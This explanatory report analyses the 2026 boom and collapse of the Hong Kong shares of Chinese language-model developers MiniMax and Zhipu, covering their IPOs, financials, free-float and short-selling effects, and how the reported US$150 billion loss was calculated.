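# The fall of MiniMax and Zhipu shares in 2026

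## What are MiniMax and Zhipu, and what did investors buy in January 2026?

MiniMax and Zhipu are Chinese developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. Both sold shares to the public in Hong Kong in January 2026, with Zhipu starting trading on the 8th and MiniMax a day later. Their shares rose many times over in the following months and then fell. By 22 October 2026, the two had lost about $150 billion of market value from their highs, and MiniMax had dropped below its initial offering price.

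Zhipu's English brand is Z.AI, and the Hong Kong exchange lists it as Knowledge Atlas Technology, stock code 2513. MiniMax trades under the code 0100.

### How a model developer earns money

A language model handles text in tokens, each of them a word or part of a word. Software makers who want a model inside their own products send requests to it through an API (application programming interface). The model's developer counts the tokens that go in and come out, and bills for them. Revenue from this business is therefore the price of a token multiplied by the number of tokens sold. MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) contains an example, for a model called M2.5 that the company released in February 2026: an hour of continuous output at 100 tokens a second costs one US dollar. That is 360,000 tokens for a dollar. (The company adds that US$10,000 would keep four such programs running for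 a year. At a dollar an hour the bill would come to about US$35,000.)

Tokens also cost money to produce, since the model has to run on expensive chips. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, which for these companies is mainly computing. MiniMax took in US$79.0 million in 2025 and spent US$59.0 million on serving customers, for a gross margin of 25.4%, up from 12.2% the year before. Gross margin leaves out research, including the computing needed to train the next model, so a developer can have a positive gross margin and still lose a lot of money overall. MiniMax spent US$252.8 million on research that year, more than three times its revenue.

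Consumer apps instead charge subscribers a fixed monthly fee, so heavy use raises the developer's costs but not its revenue. For subscriptions and other repeat business, companies often quote annualised recurring revenue (ARR), which is a recent month's repeat revenue multiplied by twelve. A company with US$10 million of repeat revenue in March has an ARR of US$120 million, even if it earned a fraction of that over the past year or loses half its customers in April.

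Both companies also publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A customer with enough computing power can use such a model without paying its developer.

### MiniMax

Yan Junjie and Yun Yeyi founded MiniMax, a Shanghai-based company that started operating in early 2022. Yan, born in 1989, had been a vice president of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, according to Deep News' *Another AI Unicorn Rushes for Hong Kong IPO* (2025), which names Alibaba and Tencent among MiniMax's backers. MiniMax disclosed in its pre-listing filing that it had raised about US$1.56 billion in seven private funding rounds. The last, in August 2025, valued the company at US$4.24 billion.

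MiniMax built models for speech and video as well as text from early on, and sold them mostly to individuals. Talkie, launched in June 2023, lets users talk with invented characters, and Xingye is its Chinese counterpart. Hailuo AI, launched in August 2024, generates video from a written description. In the first nine months of 2025, Talkie and Xingye brought in 35% of MiniMax's revenue, and more than half of that 35% came from advertising. Hailuo brought in another 33%. Most of the rest came from the Open Platform, the API business for developers and companies. In October 2025 MiniMax released M2, a text model aimed at programmers. It became the first Chinese model to exceed 50 billion tokens a day on OpenRouter, a service that sends developers' requests to many companies' models.

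MiniMax reported that consumer products made up 67% of its revenue in 2025, with the remaining 33% coming from its Open Platform and other business services. Customers outside mainland China accounted for 73% of revenue. Total revenue grew 159% from a low base of US$30.5 million in 2024.

MiniMax publishes two versions of its loss. The total loss for 2025 was US$1,871.6 million, nearly 24 times its revenue. Most of this, US$1,589.9 million, was an accounting charge on financial liabilities, mainly the preferred shares that early investors held. Those investors had a right to redeem their shares, so MiniMax recorded the shares as a debt, which grew as the company became more valuable. It counted that increase as a loss, though no cash left the company. The preferred shares converted into ordinary shares at the listing.

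MiniMax's adjusted loss excludes this charge, listing costs and share awards to staff. It was US$250.9 million, slightly more than the US$244.2 million of 2024. The adjusted figure is a much better guide than the unadjusted loss to how much money the business was using. Share awards are a real cost to the other shareholders, but they came to only US$24.0 million. At the end of 2025, before receiving any money from the offering, MiniMax held US$1,050.3 million in cash and short-term investments, enough to cover about four years of losses at that rate.

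MiniMax was also facing a lawsuit when it listed. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery had sued it in California in September 2025, alleging that Hailuo copied their film characters. MiniMax denied the claim and estimated that damages would be at most US$75 million, close to its revenue for the year.

### Zhipu

Zhipu is older and closer to the Chinese state and universities. Caixin Global (2025) reported that it started in 2019 at Tsinghua University in Beijing, which incubated it. Its co-founders include Liu Debing, who chairs the board, Tang Jie and Zhang Peng. Knowledge Atlas Technology's *發售價及配發結果公告* (2026), the announcement of its offer price and share allotments, shows that both private and public money is invested in the company. After the offering, the venture firm Legend Capital held 6.2%, the food-delivery company Meituan 3.9% and Tencent 1.6%. Investment funds from Beijing,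 Hangzhou and Zhuhai also held shares. The founders and the staff shareholding vehicles that Liu controls kept 30%.

Zhipu's main models are called GLM. It released GLM-4.5, an open-weight model, in July 2025 and GLM-4.6, which was better at programming, in September. Zhipu also sold access to them through an API, but most of its revenue came from Chinese businesses and government bodies, many of which wanted a model installed on their own machines or in a private cloud so that their data stayed with them. These customers pay for a delivered system, and Zhipu books the revenue when they accept it, which is closer to software contracting than to selling tokens by usage. Customers that run the model on their own hardware also bear the computing cost, which probably helps explain why Zhipu's gross margin, 50% in the first half of 2025, was about twice MiniMax's. The drawback is that Zhipu depends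 on a few large contracts, with five customers supplying 40% of its revenue in those six months.

Linklaters (2026), a law firm that worked on the listing, described Zhipu as China's largest independent developer of general-purpose large models by 2024 revenue, and the second largest overall. The market was so young that Zhipu ranked this high with 2024 revenue of only 312 million yuan, or about US$43 million.

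Zhipu's revenue reached 191 million yuan in the first half of 2025, more than four times that of a year earlier, and Caixin Global put its net loss at 2.36 billion yuan (about US$330 million). That figure is the total loss, while MiniMax's is adjusted, so comparing the two directly would make Zhipu look worse than it was. But research spending alone was 1.59 billion yuan, eight times revenue, so costs far exceeded income on any measure. For the full year, Stockopedia's *2513 — Knowledge Atlas Technology JSC Share News* lists an unlabelled 724.33 million yuan next to the company's market value. This is most likely its 2025 revenue. If so, sales more than doubled in the year, and nearly three quarters of them came in the second half.

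### The two offerings

Zhipu sold 37.4 million new shares at HK$116.20 each, raising HK$4.35 billion (about US$560 million) before costs. Multiplying that price by the 440.2 million shares in issue after the sale gives a market value of about HK$51 billion. Baker McKenzie (2026), another of the law firms involved, reports the same figure. This value includes the 51% of shares that were not listed in Hong Kong.

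Investors could trade very few of Zhipu's shares after the listing. Eleven cornerstone investors, institutions with a guaranteed allocation, took 69% of the offering, including 32% that went to one fund linked to an existing shareholder. In return, they accepted a lock-up, a ban on selling, until 7 July 2026. Chinese law also barred everyone who had owned shares before the listing, together holding 91.5% of the company, from selling until 7 January 2027. This left a free float, the shares that investors can trade, of about 11.7 million shares, or 2.7% of the total. The underwriters had sold another 5.6 million shares on top of the basic offering, but even with these the free float was below 4%. Zhipu warned buyers in the same announcement that, with ownership so concentrated, even small trades could move the price a great deal.

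Small investors in Hong Kong applied for 1,159 times the shares first set aside for them. Their orders came to about HK$250 billion, five times what the company was worth. The exchange's rules then raised the public's portion from 5% to 20% of the offering, but people who applied for the minimum of 100 shares still had only a one-in-twenty chance of getting them. Ratios this large are a poor guide to how much stock people want to own, because applicants who expect a tiny allocation have reason to ask for more than they want.

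The first day of trading, 8 January, confirmed this. Knowledge Atlas Technology later disclosed that China International Capital Corporation, the bank responsible for steadying the price, had bought 722,600 shares at between HK$116.10 and HK$116.20, making its last purchase that day. Despite the oversubscription, the shares had traded at the offer price and slightly below it within hours. China Daily (2026) reported that they recovered to HK$131.50, 13% above the offer price, which gave Zhipu a market value of HK$57.89 billion.

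MiniMax had a much easier time. It offered 25.4 million shares at between HK$151 and HK$165, with an option to add 3.8 million if demand was strong, and priced them at the top of the range. Davis Polk's *MiniMax Group HK$4.8 billion IPO* puts the money raised at about HK$4.8 billion, which at HK$165 a share must include the extra shares. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Developer MiniMax Launches Hong Kong IPO, Targets Jan. 9 Debut* lists 14 cornerstone investors, including Alibaba, with orders of about HK$2.7 billion, or some 56% of the final total. At HK$165, roughly US$21, the new shareholders paid 40% more per share than private investors had paid five months earlier. Their shares carry one vote each, while the founders' shares carry ten on most matters.

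Institutions bid for more than 70 times the MiniMax shares open to them, The Edge Singapore reported, citing people familiar with the deal. The buyers included the fund managers Baillie Gifford and Schroders, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC and the manager of Norway's oil fund. Zhipu's ratio was 15, but that probably includes cornerstone investors, whom MiniMax's ratio excludes. If so, removing them brings Zhipu's ratio to a little over 50. Part of the remaining difference may be because Zhipu barred American investors from its offering, in line with US rules on investment in Chinese technology, whereas MiniMax could sell to large institutions in the United States.

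MiniMax closed at HK$345 on 9 January, up 109%, with a market value of about US$13.5 billion, according to Caproasia's *China AI Startup MiniMax Hong Kong IPO Share Price Increased +109%* (2026). The two companies had been worth almost the same at their offer prices, but after each had traded for one day, MiniMax was worth about 1.8 times as much as Zhipu.

The price-to-sales ratio, a common measure of valuation, is a company's market value divided by its annual revenue. A company worth US$100 million with sales of US$20 million has a ratio of 5. At its first-day close, MiniMax was worth about 440 times its revenue for 2024, the last full year for which buyers had accounts, and 171 times its 2025 revenue, which was not yet known. Zhipu closed its first day at roughly 170 times its 2024 revenue. If the 724 million yuan is its 2025 revenue, its ratio for that year was a little over 70, so investors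 paid more than twice as much per dollar of 2025 sales for MiniMax as for Zhipu.

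## How far did the shares fall, and what does the $150 billion count?

MiniMax soon lost its lead over Zhipu. The two shares moved similarly until March, when MiniMax reached HK$1,330, eight times its offer price, and then began to weaken. Zhipu kept rising, with interruptions, until it reached HK$2,980 on 22 June, more than 25 times its offer price. By then Zhipu was worth about five times as much as MiniMax, according to *智谱六个月内市值突破万亿港元，同期MiniMax股价腰斩* (2026), an analysis on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅).

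The table covers both shares from the offerings to early December. An asterisk marks a price or change recorded during the trading day, and all other market prices are closing prices. The market values count every share in issue, including those that nobody could yet sell.

| Date (2026) | Event | MiniMax price (HK$) | MiniMax value (HK$ bn) | Zhipu price (HK$) | Zhipu value (HK$ bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
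| January | Offer price | 165.00 | 50 | 116.20 | 51 |
| 8 and 9 January | First day of trading | 345.00 | 105 | 131.50 | 58 |
| March | MiniMax's high | 1,330* | 417 | – | – |
| 29 May | Start of a two-week slide | 840 | 264 | 1,993* | 889 |
| 12 June | End of the slide | 396 | 124 | 1,097 | 489 |
| 22 June | Zhipu's high | 616.50 | 193 | 2,980* | 1,329 |
| 8 July | Zhipu's first lock-up expiry | up 17%* | – | up 16%* | – |
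| 9 July | MiniMax's first lock-up expiry | up 4%* | – | up 15%* | – |
| 17 July | Moonshot releases Kimi K3 | 216 | 75 | 1,107 | 515 |
| 18 August | Four days after Zhipu's GLM-5.3 | 293* | 102 | 1,000* | 466 |
| 22 October | MiniMax closes below its offer price | 160.70 | 56 | 460.80 | 215 |
| 4 December | MiniMax's new M4 model | about 155 | 55 | – | – |

Zhipu's shares swung sharply just before their peak. Caixin's *AI Stocks Zhipu, MiniMax Slide as Lock-Up Expirations Near* (2026) reported that they fell 45% in the two weeks after their 29 May high. Ten days later, they traded at 2.7 times their 12 June close. MiniMax closed at HK$840 on 29 May, according to Lee's *From scarcity to execution*, then fell 53% over the same two weeks and recovered only part of the loss.

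Both shares rose on the days in July when the first lock-ups ended. *大模型港股涨幅扩大，MINIMAX、智谱涨超16%*, a news flash from the technology site 钛媒体 (TMTPost), reported that they were up by 16% and 17% on the afternoon of 8 July. 财联社's *MINIMAX解禁首日港股AI双雄仍延续强势 智谱一度涨超20%* (2026), a midday market report, recorded gains the next day. MiniMax then fell quickly, and by 16 July it stood at about HK$256, less than half its price on 22 June.

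Zhipu's worst day in this chronology was 17 July, when Moonshot AI, a Chinese rival, released a model called Kimi K3. Zhipu fell 28% and MiniMax 16%, according to TechWeb's *智谱跌超28% MiniMax跌超15%* (2026). Zhipu lost about HK$205 billion (US$26 billion) in market value between one close and the next. MiniMax had partly recovered by 18 August, when Yicai reported its shares at HK$293 even after a 12% drop that morning. Zhipu was down nearly 17% the same morning and touched HK$1,000.

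MiniMax's shares closed below their January offer price of HK$165 for the first time on 22 October. They fell as low as HK$158.10 and ended the day at HK$160.70, according to *MiniMax破发！大模型价格战白热化 双雄回撤均超八成* (2026), a report on the financial portal Eastmoney (东方财富网). Zhipu's shares fell another 7.1% that day but still traded at about four times their offer price.

MiniMax fell below its October low before recovering in December. Later prices imply that it closed at about HK$111 on 2 December, a third below the offer price. It rose by more than 19% on 3 December (马, 2026, *港股大模型“双雄”齐涨，MINIMAX涨超19%*). The next day it was up almost 48% at one point in the morning but closed up 17% (第一财经, 2026, *港股收盘丨恒指跌1.17% MINIMAX-W收涨超17%*). By midday on Monday 7 December it was back above its offer price, at HK$175.20 (伊, 2026, *大模型龙头，暴涨超18%*). Zhipu rose much less, by about 3% on 3 December and 2% on 4 December.

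### Where the $150 billion comes from

*中国AI模型开发商股价似未见底 MiniMax和智谱市值共跌1500亿美元* (商业周刊, the Chinese edition of Bloomberg Businessweek, 23 October 2026) puts the two companies' combined loss of market value at US$150 billion, measured from each company's own high. The article doesn't show the calculation, but it reports that MiniMax had been up 650% at its March high and that Zhipu had fallen 81% from its June high, which is enough to reconstruct the total.

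A 650% gain on HK$165 gives a price of HK$1,237.50. MiniMax traded higher than that, at HK$1,330, which would be a gain of 706%. The article must therefore use a lower peak, most likely the highest closing price. The same is true of Zhipu. A fall from HK$2,980 to HK$460.80 is 84.5%, whereas a fall of 81% implies a peak of about HK$2,425.

Market value also depends on the number of shares. Caixin's *解禁期临近 智谱、MiniMax两周时间股价接近腰斩* (2026), a Chinese-language report on the June slide, gives Zhipu's share count as 446 million. MiniMax had about 314 million shares, based on dividing the HK$263.5 billion market value in China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (2026) by the HK$840 closing price. Both companies sold new shares in July, and TechWeb's prices and market values for 17 July imply that Zhipu then had about 466 million shares and MiniMax about 349 million. The figures below multiply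 the earlier share counts by the highs and the later counts by the prices on 22 October.

| HK$ billion | MiniMax | Zhipu | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value at the highest price during a day | 417 | 1,329 | 1,746 |
| Value at the highest close | 388 | 1,082 | 1,470 |
| Value at the close on 22 October | 56 | 215 | 271 |
| Loss from the highest price during a day | 361 | 1,114 | 1,475 |
| Loss from the highest close | 332 | 867 | 1,199 |

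At HK$7.84 to the US dollar, the combined loss is US$188 billion measured from the highest intraday prices and US$153 billion measured from the highest closing prices. Bloomberg almost certainly used closing prices. Because Zhipu's 81% fall is a rounded figure, its highest close could have been between about HK$2,360 and HK$2,490, which puts the combined loss from closing prices between US$149 billion and US$157 billion.

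Eastmoney counted from the highest prices reached during the trading day, so it reported falls of about 88% for MiniMax and 85% for Zhipu, and a loss of over HK$1 trillion for Zhipu alone. Either starting point is valid, but closing prices are usually better for this calculation, since a price that lasted a few minutes on a frantic day is a poor measure of what investors thought a company was worth.

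The July share sales make only a small difference to the loss. The closing value on 22 October includes about US$2 billion of new shares that did not exist at the peak. Without them, the loss from the highest closes would be US$155 billion. Multiplying the old peak prices by the new share counts would be a more serious error, because it would include losses on shares that nobody owned at the time and give a total of about US$165 billion.

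Zhipu accounts for most of the US$150 billion loss, with a share of 72% based on closing prices and 76% based on the highest prices during a day. MiniMax fell by a larger percentage but contributed less to the total because it was worth much less at its peak. Zhipu's early shareholders were still well ahead, while MiniMax had dropped below its offer price.

The $150 billion figure also depends heavily on a short period in June. Zhipu was worth HK$489 billion on 12 June and about HK$1,082 billion at its highest close later that month. That increase of HK$593 billion equals more than two thirds of what Zhipu lost afterwards. From 12 June to 22 October, Zhipu's share price fell by 58%, which is still a steep fall but much smaller than the 81% drop from its highest close.

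Bloomberg's figure also starts from the sum of two highs that came about three months apart, a total the two companies never reached at the same time. When Zhipu peaked, MiniMax had already lost half its value. At Zhipu's highest close, on 22 June, the two companies were together worth about US$163 billion. By 22 October they had lost roughly US$128 billion of that.

### Who gained and who lost

A company's market value is the price of the latest share trade multiplied by the total number of shares. If Zhipu's share price drops by HK$100, its market value falls by about HK$47 billion, even if only a few thousand shares changed hands. The US$150 billion is therefore a fall in market value, not money that investors paid in and the companies then lost. The two companies together raised about US$1.2 billion in their January offerings.

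About US$101 billion of the loss, or two thirds, was on Zhipu's pre-listing shares, which are locked up until January 2027. Their owners became very rich on paper in June and much less rich by October, but could not have sold at any point. They may still have suffered a real loss if they borrowed or made plans based on the June value.

At the highest price on 22 June, Zhipu's free float was worth only about HK$52 billion, but trading in those shares set the value of the whole company at HK$1.33 trillion. The other owners probably could not have sold more than a small part of their holdings at anything like that price.

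Buyers of the tradable shares lost real money, but most of it went to other investors. Someone who bought a Zhipu share in June for HK$2,400 paid that money to the seller, who kept it when the price collapsed. Each buyer's loss depends almost entirely on when they bought. The next table shows what HK$10,000 invested in the shares would have been worth by 22 October, before trading costs.

| Bought at | MiniMax | Zhipu |
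|---|---|---|
| Offer price | HK$9,740 | HK$39,660 |
| First-day close | HK$4,660 | HK$35,040 |
| Highest close | HK$1,300 | HK$1,900 |

The choice of company made little difference to investors who bought at the top, but a great deal to those who bought in January. MiniMax doubled on its first day, so people who bought at that day's close had lost more than half their money by October, while buyers in the offering were down by less than 3%. Zhipu had a slow first day, so its early buyers did far better. A small investor who was allotted the minimum of 100 Zhipu shares paid HK$11,620 for them. Those shares were worth HK$46,080 on 22 October, after briefly reaching HK$298,000.

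Zhipu's cornerstone investors could sell from 8 July, and even after the crash of 17 July the price was more than nine times what they had paid. MiniMax's cornerstone investors could still have sold at a 31% profit at that day's close. Both companies also benefited, because they sold new shares in July, when the market price was well above its October level. The buyers of those shares bore the subsequent loss.

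The investors in MiniMax's last private round, in August 2025, paid the equivalent of about HK$118 a share. They were still 36% ahead on 22 October, but by 2 December the shares had fallen to about HK$111, leaving these investors with a small loss too.

Some of the losses fell on investors in index funds, who had not chosen either company themselves. Both shares joined the Hang Seng Tech Index, which tracks large technology companies in Hong Kong, on 8 June, according to 财新. Funds that copy the index had to buy them around that date. Between 12 June and 22 October, both shares lost more than half of their value.

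## Why had the shares risen so high?

Investors who wanted shares in a company that mainly built language models had few choices in the first half of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic, the leading American developers, had not listed. Tencent and Alibaba also build models, but most of their profit comes from other businesses. Sun (2026) noted on 7 June that MiniMax and Zhipu were still the only two mainstream independent model developers with listed shares. Lee cites Xiong Wei, an analyst at the bank UBS, who also pointed out that investors could buy shares in few such companies anywhere in the world. The extra amount investors pay for a share because they have few alternatives is called a scarcity premium.

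The shares were also scarce. HSBC estimated that investors could freely trade only 5% of MiniMax's shares and 4% of Zhipu's before the lock-ups expired in July, according to *China's hot, unprofitable AI stocks are hard to short until July*, a mid-May Bloomberg report by Yu and Vishnoi.

### Why pessimists had little influence on the price

An investor who thinks a share is too expensive can borrow it, sell it, and hope to buy it back for less before returning it. This is called short selling, and it pushes an inflated price down, but it needs someone with shares to lend. *Market Flash on 2513 HK* (2026), a note from EquiLend, which tracks securities lending, shows that short sellers had borrowed as much as 96.8% of the Zhipu shares on offer. By 29 May, only 290,000 of the 3.2 million shares in the lending pool were left to borrow.

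Borrowing the shares was also expensive. Yu and Vishnoi put the annual cost at about 39% of the share's value for MiniMax and 27% for Zhipu, compared with 0.25% for an ordinary, heavily traded share. Put warrants, which pay off when a share falls, let investors bet against a company without borrowing its shares, but banks had issued hardly any on either company since late April. Over the same period they had issued at least 26 call warrants, which pay off when a share rises, on each.

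The risk of a large loss probably deterred short sellers more than the fee did. MiniMax fell from roughly HK$825 in mid-May to a close of HK$356.80 on 2 July, according to 第一财经, so shorting it over those seven weeks would have made 57% before fees of about 5%. The same bet against Zhipu would have lost 57%, and at the worst moment the loss would have been about 167%.

### How a small free float raises the price

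In *Asset Float and Speculative Bubbles*, Hong, Scheinkman and Xiong (2005; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2006) worked out what happens to a share's price in these conditions. They had American internet companies in mind, many of which listed in the late 1990s with about 80% of their shares locked up.

Their model has two groups of investors who disagree about what a share is worth. Neither group can sell short. Both dislike risk, so the more shares a group already holds, the less it will pay for another. Let A be the optimists' valuation, B the pessimists' valuation, Q the number of tradable shares, and c the discount a group demands for each share it has to hold. There are two cases:

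- If A − B is larger than cQ, the optimists hold every share and the price is A − cQ.
- If A − B is smaller than cQ, both groups hold shares and the price is (A + B)/2 − cQ/2.

In the first case, the pessimists' opinion has no effect on the price because they own no shares to sell.

Suppose that optimists value a share at HK$1,000 and pessimists at HK$400, and that each group wants a discount of HK$10 for every million shares it holds. These numbers are invented, not estimates for either company. If short selling were free and unlimited, the second formula would apply however far apart the two groups' valuations were. The table shows the resulting comparison.

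| Tradable shares | Who holds them without short selling | Price without short selling | Price with free short selling | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | Optimists only | HK$900 | HK$650 | HK$250 |
| 40 million | Optimists only | HK$600 | HK$500 | HK$100 |
| 80 million | Both groups | HK$300 | HK$300 | None |

With 10 million shares, the optimists can easily hold the whole supply, and the price stays close to their own valuation. If short selling were free, the pessimists would borrow and sell 25 million shares, and the optimists would have to hold 35 million, which they would do only at HK$650. As the number of tradable shares grows, the optimists have to take on more risk and the price falls, until it is low enough for pessimists to buy too. Beyond 60 million shares, the ban on short selling no longer affects the price.

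A share's price can exceed what anyone currently thinks it is worth. Suppose two groups of investors both value a share at HK$700 today, but everyone expects the next piece of news to lead one group to value it at HK$1,000 and the other at HK$400. Each group is equally likely to be the optimistic one. If there are 10 million tradable shares, the price after the news will be HK$900 whichever group turns optimistic. It makes sense to pay almost HK$900 today, since the buyer can either keep the share or sell it to someone more enthusiastic. Hong and colleagues call this opportunity a "resale option". It loses value as the free float grows, because optimists can't absorb a large supply at such a high price.

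Hong and colleagues also assume that investors disagree because they are overconfident, with each group trusting a different piece of public information too much. In their model, company insiders judge the same information correctly, and everyone knows in advance when the lock-up ends. Outside investors still misjudge what insiders will do, because each group assumes that the insiders share its opinion. This pushes the price up further before the lock-up ends and makes it likely to drop on the day the lock-up ends.

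Of the model's assumptions, the ban on short selling fits Hong Kong least well. According to S&P Global figures cited by Yu and Vishnoi, short positions were less than 4% of each company's shares, which could still be large relative to a free float of 4% or 5%. Pessimists had some influence on the price, so the model probably overstates the effect.

Hong and colleagues also tested how far a price might fall when the free float quadruples. The drop was about 22% when the overpricing came entirely from differences in initial opinion, and 74% when a quarter of it came from the resale option. Both results assume that 80% of the initial price was a bubble. The model can therefore show that a small free float can support a very high price, but it can't measure how much of Zhipu's or MiniMax's price was excessive.

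The best evidence for the theory comes from China. Hong and colleagues describe a study by Mei, Scheinkman and Xiong of several dozen companies that had two classes of shares between 1994 and 2000. The classes carried identical rights, but only domestic investors could buy A-shares and only foreigners could buy B-shares. A-shares cost on average 400% more and changed hands five times as often. The price gap was smaller for companies with more tradable A-shares. Differences in business prospects can't explain the gap, because both classes were claims on the same business, although the two groups of investors also differed in what else they could buy.

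Pénasse, Renneboog and Scheinkman (2020), in *When a Master Dies*, tested the theory on art, where an artist's early death permanently limits the supply of work. After such deaths, prices rose by 54.7% and the volume of resales by 63.2%. The theory predicts both higher prices and more trading when supply is small. But a death also brings an artist publicity, so this evidence is weaker than the comparison of Chinese share classes.

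### Zhipu's jump in June

Zhipu's highest close, on 22 June, was more than double its close ten days earlier. The rise began with a weekend of news. The small free float can't explain it, because the float had been small since January.

On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). 虎嗅 reported that the news reached China on the morning of Saturday 13 June as a ban on access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from outside the United States. At 2.19 that afternoon, Zhipu announced that its new model, GLM-5.2, was open to everyone, arguing that frontier intelligence should not belong to a few people or be subject to sudden withdrawal.

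Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was a good alternative for foreign developers, who could no longer use Fable 5. It is an open-weight model, so nobody can cut off a developer who has already downloaded it. It also runs on chips from Huawei and several other Chinese makers. It scored 1,595 on Code Arena, a site that compares models' programming in blind tests, and only Fable 5 ranked higher. Zhipu also raised its API prices by at least 30%, while many Chinese rivals were cutting theirs.

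Publicity added to the excitement. On 18 June Elon Musk predicted on social media that Chinese models would match Fable in about the first quarter of 2027. Tang Jie, Zhipu's co-founder, replied that it wouldn't take that long.

Cailianshe's *港股AI双雄遭空头伏击，7月迎超千亿港元解禁潮* (2026) also points to money from mainland China. In two weeks, mainland investors bought a net HK$5 billion or more of Zhipu's shares through Stock Connect, which links the mainland and Hong Kong exchanges. At HK$2,000 a share, HK$5 billion buys 2.5 million shares, about a fifth of Zhipu's free float at listing. A purchase of that size would have raised the price much less if owners of the other shares had been free to sell.

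Cailianshe says this buying caused a short squeeze. When a borrowed share rises sharply, short sellers have to provide more collateral or buy the share back to limit their losses, and their purchases push the price up further. This is plausible because, according to EquiLend, short sellers had borrowed nearly every Zhipu share available to borrow two weeks earlier. But neither source reports how many shares short sellers bought back in June, so the size of the squeeze is unknown.

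Comparing Zhipu with MiniMax roughly separates the effect of Zhipu's own news from the general excitement. MiniMax's shares rose 56% between 12 and 22 June, even though the company had halved the price of its latest model, M3, earlier that month. Most of that rise probably reflected enthusiasm for listed Chinese AI developers in general, plus some recovery from the shares' earlier slide. If Zhipu's shares had also gained 56%, they would have closed at about HK$1,710. Their highest close was around HK$2,425, 42% higher, and GLM-5.2 is the most obvious reason for the difference.

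Zhipu fell nearly 17% on 2 July, the day after Anthropic's models returned, possibly because investors had been counting on a longer absence. But MiniMax fell nearly 15% the same day, and the analysts 第一财经 interviewed mentioned the coming lock-up expiries and a recovery in the big internet companies instead.

### Did joining the Hang Seng Tech Index help?

Index funds had to buy shares in both companies when they joined the index on 8 June, and this should have had a large effect on prices because so few shares were available. GMT8 Press' *Retreat of Short Sellers Opens Valuation Window for Hong Kong’s AI Leaders* forecast in early May that these funds would buy US$1.25 billion to US$1.75 billion of the two shares. At mid-May prices, and using HSBC's estimates of the free float, all the tradable shares were worth about US$4.2 billion, so index funds would have needed between 30% and 42% of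 them.

Yet both shares were falling when they joined the index, and Caixin reported on 12 June that they had kept falling afterwards. This may be because investors knew from the forecast, more than a month ahead, that index funds were likely to buy the shares, so they could buy first and sell to the funds in June. If many did this, the expectation of joining the index helped raise prices in May, and the joining itself had little effect. Index membership probably contributed more to the high of 29 May than to that of 22 June.

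### Buying Zhipu and selling MiniMax short

During the spring, many investors began to judge the two companies separately. Early in the year they had been excited about video generation and consumer apps, which favoured MiniMax. Then OpenAI shut down Sora, its video product, and investors turned to coding and agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own). Huxiu (虎嗅) cites this shift as one reason Zhipu overtook MiniMax.

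By mid-June Zhipu had risen 170% since the end of March, while MiniMax had lost about half its value. 张's *智谱与MiniMax两级分化！市场出现AI大模型“多空配对交易”* relayed a Bloomberg report that buying Zhipu and selling MiniMax short had become a popular way to profit from the gap. An investor who puts equal amounts into both sides of this pair trade makes money as long as Zhipu does better than MiniMax, even if both shares fall. If both fall by 30%, the gain on the MiniMax short cancels the loss on Zhipu.

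Leonid Mironov, a portfolio manager at Gavekal Capital, told Bloomberg that the trade was very profitable. He thought Zhipu had a better model, had more potential to earn money, and was better at persuading investors that its customers would stay. Analysts' forecasts of Zhipu's sales had risen by nearly 250% since the start of the year and had overtaken those for MiniMax. Zhipu had also raised prices without losing sales, while MiniMax had cut its price, which JPMorgan analyst Olivia Xu took as a sign that its model was weaker than expected. She lowered her target for MiniMax's shares from HK$1,100 to HK$400, according to Wallstreetcn's *4100亿跌到1000亿，MiniMax怎么了？* (2026).

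The July lock-up expiries gave investors another reason, since they would release a much larger proportion of MiniMax's shares than of Zhipu's. Having more MiniMax shares available to sell could push the price down, and having more to lend would make short selling cheaper.

Some analysts were less convinced. Bank of America recommended buying both stocks and expected MiniMax to catch up after the release. Felix Wang of the research firm Hedgeye warned that betting against MiniMax had become popular and that Zhipu faced similar long-term problems. He was the only analyst in Bloomberg's survey with the equivalent of a sell recommendation on Zhipu, citing cheap competition from DeepSeek and the prospect of other AI companies going public.

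The trade worked very well on the days the lock-ups ended. Zhipu closed up 13% on 8 July. MiniMax lost its early gain the next day and closed down nearly 18%, at HK$297.40. But Zhipu fell more than MiniMax in the crash of 17 July, so someone who had bought HK$100 of Zhipu and shorted HK$100 of MiniMax lost about HK$13 that day. TMTPost's *Kimi K3发布后，最慌的不是英伟达* reported that Zhipu fell another 19.6% on the next trading day.

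The trade's profit or loss depended on when an investor opened and closed it. The table shows the result of buying HK$100 of Zhipu shares and shorting HK$100 of MiniMax shares, based on closing prices and excluding borrowing costs. For Zhipu's close on 22 June, it uses the estimate of HK$2,425.

| Trade opened | Closed on 2 July | Closed on 17 July | Closed on 22 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | +HK$70 | +HK$46 | +HK$1 |
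| 22 June | +HK$14 | +HK$11 | −HK$7 |
| 2 July | – | +HK$3 | −HK$19 |

People who opened the trade in the spring and closed it by early July made a lot of money. Those who opened it on 12 June and held it until October made almost nothing, and any borrowing fee would have turned that into a loss. The investors were right that MiniMax would keep falling, but Zhipu fell just as far from its 12 June level. MiniMax's recovery in early December would have cost anyone still shorting its shares another 58% in three trading days.

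### How much of the rise did growth justify?

Both businesses were growing quickly, and optimists had good reasons to raise their valuations. Zhipu's revenue rose 132% in 2025 to 724 million yuan, a figure that Lee confirms. Only 190 million yuan of that came from its API business, but by March 2026 that business alone had an ARR of about 1.7 billion yuan (US$250 million), 60 times as much as a year earlier, according to 虎嗅. MiniMax's ARR reached US$150 million in February, nearly twice its 2025 revenue.

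In early July, JPMorgan still thought Zhipu was undervalued. It raised its target price from HK$1,800 to HK$2,000, according to 鲍's *解禁日“不跌反涨”近13%后，智谱折价配售315亿港元*, and argued that investors had not fully priced in the growth that open-weight models could bring. By 17 July, the shares were at HK$1,107.

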